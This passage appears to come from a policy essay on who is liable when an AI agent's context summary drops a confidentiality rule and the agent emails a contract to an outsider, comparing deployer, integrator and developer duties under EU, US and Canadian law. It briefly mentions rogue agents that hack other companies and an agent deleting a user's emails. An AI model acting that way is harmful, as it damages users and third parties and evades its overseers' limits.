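Suppose a leak like this happens to one customer in a thousand each year, so $PL$ is 200 euros. Re-inserting a rule adds very little text, so the integrator's main cost is building and testing the feature. If that costs 20,000 euros a year and the integrator has 500 customers, $B$ is 40 euros per customer. This is less than $PL$, so skipping the feature is negligent.

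If approving outside emails would cost the furniture maker 1,000 euros a year, $B$ exceeds $PL$. Approval would pay for itself only if leaks were more than five times as likely, or if it also prevented other kinds of mistakes. These figures are invented, but real integrators also have the advantage of spreading the cost of one repair over all their customers.

### The deployer and its named owner

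Under the simplest scheme, the furniture maker must pay the supplier and name an employee who must explain what the agent did. The supplier has a contract with the furniture maker and may never have heard of the integrator. The furniture maker also chose to give an agent access to both its contracts and its email, and can switch the agent off.

A named owner helps inside the firm too. Without one, the manager, the colleague and the IT department could each assume someone else was checking the agent.

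The main weakness of holding the deployer responsible is that it may have little control over the part that failed. The furniture maker can't rewrite the summariser, and a small firm probably can't negotiate a contract that makes the integrator cover its losses. It would then pay for a mistake that the integrator could have prevented for 40 euros.

The named owner may be blamed for a failure they had little control over. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes this happening to human operators of automated systems. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, though a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the expense of the person nearest to it. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after iced-up speed sensors caused the autopilot to disconnect.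 Public accounts focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had shaped the situation.

The idea fits the contract case well. The colleague's request looks careless in the log because she asked the agent to send a contract to a list of people without checking who they were. She had no way to know about the rule, but the log doesn't show that. The owner is also exposed to blame if the job consists only of signing reports. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that writers often call for a human in the loop without specifying what that person reviews, what information they have, or what authority they have to overrule.

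An owner who can read the logs, refuse an update and stop the agent can fairly be held responsible for what it does. The firm should still pay any compensation itself, since it saved money by using the agent.

### The integrator who wrote the scaffold

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) derives the integrator's responsibility from Promise Theory, a way of analysing systems whose parts act independently. Each part can make promises only about its own behaviour. Whoever receives something decides whether to use it, and so is responsible for using it. Burgess calls this the Downstream Principle.

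Because the scaffold acts on the model's text, the integrator is responsible for "accepting and acting on the reply", however bad the reply is. In the contract case, the scaffold accepted a summary without checking that it still contained the rule, then accepted the model's request to email an outside address. The integrator could have added a check at either point.

This scheme has the advantage of placing the loss on the party that can often prevent the harm most easily. It also fits Chen's compaction tests, in which the choice of summariser mattered most, since the integrator makes that choice.

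But the Downstream Principle doesn't single out the integrator, because it also applies to everyone further downstream. The furniture maker is downstream of the integrator, and the colleague is downstream of the furniture maker. Burgess extends responsibility this far, giving the agent's owner "ultimate responsibility" and the end user "final responsibility" for using the service at all. He also holds that accepting the terms and conditions transfers responsibility for safe use to the user.

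The freedom to refuse also means little to people who don't know what they are accepting. The colleague could have refused to use the agent, but she never saw the summary and so had no chance to reject it. Responsibility should therefore rest with the last party that had both the information and the power to act on it, here probably the integrator.

Even a supplier with a perfect claim against an integrator could go unpaid, because the integrator may be a start-up with ten employees and no insurance.

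### The model developer

*When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds fundamental gaps in legal liability for agents, especially the liability of model developers. Research ICT Africa's *Determining responsibility for agentic AI* argues that the law should hold developers responsible for technology they profit from, because users otherwise bear the social costs. Developers also tend to have more money than integrators, and a better model can improve thousands of agents at once.

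In the contract case, however, the developer neither knew the rule nor decided when to summarise. It is still relevant because its model wrote the summary. But making it pay for every such leak would give the integrator less reason to spend the 40 euros. The developer would also have to raise its prices for everyone, including integrators whose scaffolds keep the rules.

One way to narrow the scheme is to limit it to disasters. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a model bill that makes developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Strict liability means that the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness, and under this bill they wouldn't have to prove a defect either. The bill doesn't cover deployers or ordinary software developers. It wouldn't help the timber supplier, whose loss is serious but not catastrophic.

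The Future of Life Institute's separate bill on product liability defines a "substantial alteration" of a frontier model as a modification by someone other than the developer that, among other things, materially changes the model's capabilities. It is unclear whether a scaffold counts, because it doesn't change the model's weights but can greatly change what the model manages to do, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed. If the definition is meant to cover only changes to the model itself, a bill on agents needs another term for the software around it.

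Liability can also discourage developers from looking for problems, because they may fear lawsuits over risks they know about, yet society relies heavily on them to discover those risks. Ramakrishnan (2026) concludes that liability after the event is inadequate on its own and "in certain respects perverse", and calls for regulation in which public institutions or neutral experts check developers' work beforehand.

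### Several parties, by layer

Chaturvedi and colleagues divide responsibility by what each party controls. Their framework has four layers, each with its own records and accountable parties.

| Layer | Who answers | In the contract case |
|---|---|---|
| Model and its origins | Model developer, and anyone who fine-tuned the model | Which model wrote the summary, and its known limits |
| Application logic | Application developer and deploying organisation | Compaction, the email tool and the missing check |
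| Human oversight | Deploying organisation and the professional who reviews | Whether anyone approved the email |
| Governance and redress | Deploying organisation | Telling the supplier and paying it |

Responsibility is divided this way because no single party sees the whole system. The division also matches the evidence that outcomes depend on the combination of model and scaffold. *Acting with AI* (2026) supports the general approach, arguing that the law can reject "the AI did it" as an excuse without treating every harm as the act of a single party. The framework applies even to small settings, such as the threshold for flagging false statements. Chaturvedi and colleagues call the choice of that threshold an accountability decision and want the application layer to record the reasons for it.

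In practice, the deploying organisation appears in three of the four layers, so the scheme is closer to the first one than it looks. The organisation can choose or contract with the model developer but cannot command it. Chaturvedi and colleagues think accountability breaks down most often at the boundary between the two.

The framework's main weakness for agents is that it assumes a person reviews each output before anyone acts on it. Chaturvedi and colleagues acknowledge that agents break this assumption. They suggest authorising actions in advance, setting budgets for them, and providing ways to interrupt and reverse them. Reversal wouldn't help the supplier, because the consultant would still know the price. Nobody has tested the framework in a working deployment.

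Naming who answers at each layer also doesn't settle how much each one pays. Srinivasan (2026) discusses this for agents from different developers that work together, and the same options suit components from different suppliers. Suppose a court finds the integrator 60% at fault, the furniture maker 30% and the model developer 10%. (The degrees of responsibility described earlier couldn't supply these percentages.)

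If each party pays only its own share, the supplier collects 120,000, 60,000 and 20,000 euros, but if the integrator is bankrupt, it gets only 80,000 in total. Under joint and several liability, the supplier can claim the full 200,000 from any of them, and whoever pays must try to recover the rest from the others. This protects the supplier from the integrator's bankruptcy, but a developer with a 10% share could end up paying everything. Under Srinivasan's remaining option, the developer of the agent that coordinates the others is presumed to be mainly responsible unless it can prove otherwise. In the contract case, the integrator would have to pay first and then prove the others' shares, which seems fair because it has the best records.

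### Is anybody responsible for a summary nobody wrote?

No person chose to delete the manager's rule. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn can leave nobody properly responsible for what they do. In the traditional view, people are responsible for a machine only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. When a machine changes its own rules as it operates, its makers and operators can no longer predict what it will do, so blaming them would be unjust. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or accept the gap.

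This argument doesn't fit most of a scaffold well. The models in these agents generally don't learn from use after training, and people write the code around them. The integrator couldn't predict that this summary would drop this rule, but it could learn from published tests that summaries often drop similar rules. It is still responsible for the failure, just as a restaurant that leaves chicken out overnight is responsible even though it can't predict which customer will fall ill.

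The argument fits automated tuning better, though even there somebody chose the target and decided not to look at the results.

Lawyers generally resist the idea of a responsibility gap. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford white paper which argues that an agent's autonomy shouldn't by itself create one. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) finds that AI disrupts liability law less than people commonly assume and largely fits its traditional principles. Accountability also doesn't require blame, so a victim can be compensated even if no one is morally at fault. In the contract case, the supplier is more likely to lose because it can't prove what happened, or because the law doesn't cover its kind of loss, than because no one is responsible.

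### Defective software in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes proof easier and makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they weren't careless. It applies to products that firms put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

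The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product. According to its preamble, this includes software that customers use over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. An integrator that sells an agent is therefore liable for the whole agent, including a defective model or search service that it built in. The maker of the defective component is also liable, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either.

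A component maker has a defence against liability if the defect comes from the design of the larger product or from the instructions of that product's manufacturer. A model developer could use this defence if its model drops safety instructions only because the integrator limited its summaries to 15 words.

A deployer can also become a manufacturer by substantially modifying a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplying it or putting it into service. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification counts as substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates, changes or increases a hazard. Connecting a customer service agent to the controls of people's gas boilers would probably qualify, while making a search return four passages instead of three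 rarely would.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market, but not if the defect came from a software update within their control. A company that changes its scaffold every week therefore stays liable for what the latest version does.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but has help from three rules:

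- Once the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. A product without the logging that the law requires breaks such a rule.
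- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

The company can rebut all these presumptions. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. That argument would be difficult to make about rules lost in compaction, now that researchers have published several studies of the problem.

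The directive bars a company from using a contract to limit its liability to the injured person, which conflicts with Burgess's view of terms and conditions. This rule is much better for users who accept such terms without reading them.

The directive protects only natural persons. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction of data that isn't used for professional purposes. Data leaks, discrimination and purely financial losses don't count by themselves. The timber supplier has no claim under the directive, because it is a company and its loss is a financial one caused by a leak. The shop customer who lost 80 euros has no claim either. Both would have to rely on contract law or other national rules.

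Summer Yue's case comes closer to a valid claim, because deleted private emails count as destroyed data. A claim like hers could still fail if she had used the emails for work or could restore them for free. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may cover agents like OpenClaw. The EU has made proof much easier in cases of injury or property damage, but scaffolds more often cause wrong refusals, lost sales and leaks.

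The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive and then withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for legislation.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets rules for companies in advance and has regulators enforce them. It isn't mainly a way for victims to get compensation. It also applies to providers outside the Union, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Act distinguishes a system's provider, which develops it or supplies it under its own name, from its deployer, which uses it. For an agent, the integrator is usually the system's provider, and the model developer is the provider of the general-purpose model inside it.

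The EU AI Act's heaviest duties concern high-risk systems, such as those that assess credit or choose job applicants. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, providers of these systems must manage risks, test the system, build in automatic logging and allow for human oversight. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. On paper, this last duty would protect a named owner from taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

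Article 25 moves the provider's duties to another company if that company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The furniture maker would take on these duties if it began using its contract agent to rank job applicants. The article also requires a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers of tools and components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This agreement would address the boundary where Chaturvedi and colleagues see accountability break down.

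These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to National Law Review, the date for the stand-alone high-risk uses listed in the Act moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 25 and 26. High-risk systems inside products such as medical devices have until August 2028. Chaturvedi and colleagues wrote that the high-risk duties had applied since 2 August 2026, which was the date before the amendment.

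The same regulation weakened a duty that applies to ordinary agents as well. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they have to take measures to support that understanding. An agent that only emails contracts or handles refunds is probably not high-risk, so neither the furniture maker nor the shop would have to meet the stricter requirements, even in 2028.

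### The United States and Canada

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The word "modified" may be important for integrators that adapt a model or an existing agent. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it or that others share the fault.

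If the supplier sued in California, neither the furniture maker nor the integrator could claim that the agent acted alone. The furniture maker could still say that the integrator's summariser dropped the rule, and the integrator could reply that the manager should have put the rule in the system prompt. Srinivasan accepts the statute's principle but argues that it needs rules for dividing liability, logs at every handover between agents and a reliable way to trace an agent to its developer.

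Negligence claims could assign some of this responsibility. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* says courts may ask whether a company took reasonable care in choosing its AI vendor. Vendors could also face claims that they failed to warn customers about known limits. An integrator that knows its summaries omit rules and doesn't tell customers would be an obvious target.

Federal policy is unsettled. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House wants to keep AI safe through lawsuits rather than new rules, but that experts doubt existing law covers agents that go rogue. Just Security's *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) raises the same doubt. Senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To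 Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. That debate is mostly about agents that hack other companies. The contract agent did just what a colleague asked, so a law on rogue agents might not help the supplier.

US regulators' guidance on model risk tells banks how to check the models they rely on. Huyut points out that the April 2026 version excludes generative and agentic AI, and that the British equivalent covers AI only as far as banks use it in models generally. A bank must still obey consumer law when its agent cancels a loan, but this guidance doesn't tell it how to test the agent beforehand, and older practice examines the model without the scaffold.

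The Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a clear example of a deployer being held responsible for its software. A man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it told him he could claim the reduction after his journey. This contradicted another page on the airline's website, and Air Canada refused to pay. As the tribunal understood it, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

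The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia rejected this, found that the airline had negligently misled the customer, and awarded him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, but the customer didn't need any because he had screenshots of the conversation and could show that he had relied on what the chatbot told him.

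The refund customer is in a weaker position than Moffatt in one respect, because the refusal looks correct, while Moffatt could see that two of the airline's statements conflicted. The Moffatt decision comes from a small-claims tribunal, so it doesn't bind other courts. But it shows that a tribunal can resolve a small claim against the deployer without working out which component failed.

### Duties that would have changed the outcome

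In the contract case, the furniture maker should probably compensate the supplier, since that is the company the supplier dealt with. It would then be able to recover most of the money from the integrator, which could have prevented the leak most cheaply. The model developer would pay only if its model performed worse than it had led the integrator to expect. The law doesn't reliably produce this result, so the companies would have to write much of it into their contracts. Five duties would make this arrangement workable.

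The integrator should tell its customers when the scaffold summarises, which model writes the summary and which instructions are always kept. If the manager had known this, she could have had the rule put in the system prompt. Integrators may object that such details help competitors and attackers. Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest separate internal and external disclosures, and integrators could give customers the important facts in confidence.

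Huyut recommends validating the model and scaffold together. The integrator can run general tests, but only the furniture maker knows its own rules. To test a rule about outside email, the furniture maker could state the rule, fill a long session with ordinary work and then ask the agent to email an outside test address.

A log of emails would show that the agent sent the contract but not why. The integrator also needs to store each summary and the text it replaced, or nobody can show that the summary dropped the rule. At present the integrator has a reason not to store them, because a company can disclose only the evidence it has. Unless the law required the log, an integrator that never saved the summary may be harder to sue than one that did. The furniture maker can counter this by requiring the logs in its agreement with the integrator and specifying that a missing log counts against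 the integrator. Full logs also contain confidential material, including the contract the agent sent, so the companies must limit who can read them and how long they keep them.

**Recording changes.** If the integrator switched to a cheaper summariser the week before the leak, the date of the switch could determine who pays. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that deployers typically can't compel a model provider to announce its updates, which leaves contract clauses and regulation as ways to require notice. A useful record includes the old and new versions, the person who approved the change and the tests they ran.

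**Notice and appeal.** The supplier needs to know about a leak before it can complain. Data protection law requires notice of some leaks of personal data, but the supplier's timber prices aren't personal data, so it should ask for a contract term that requires notice. People an agent refuses need to know that software shaped the decision and how to reach a person who can change it. That person should review the full file, because rereading only what the agent saw would probably lead to the same refusal. If an action can't be reversed, notice has to come before it happens. If the scaffold had held emails to outsiders for ten minutes and alerted the manager, she could have stopped the contract from being sent.
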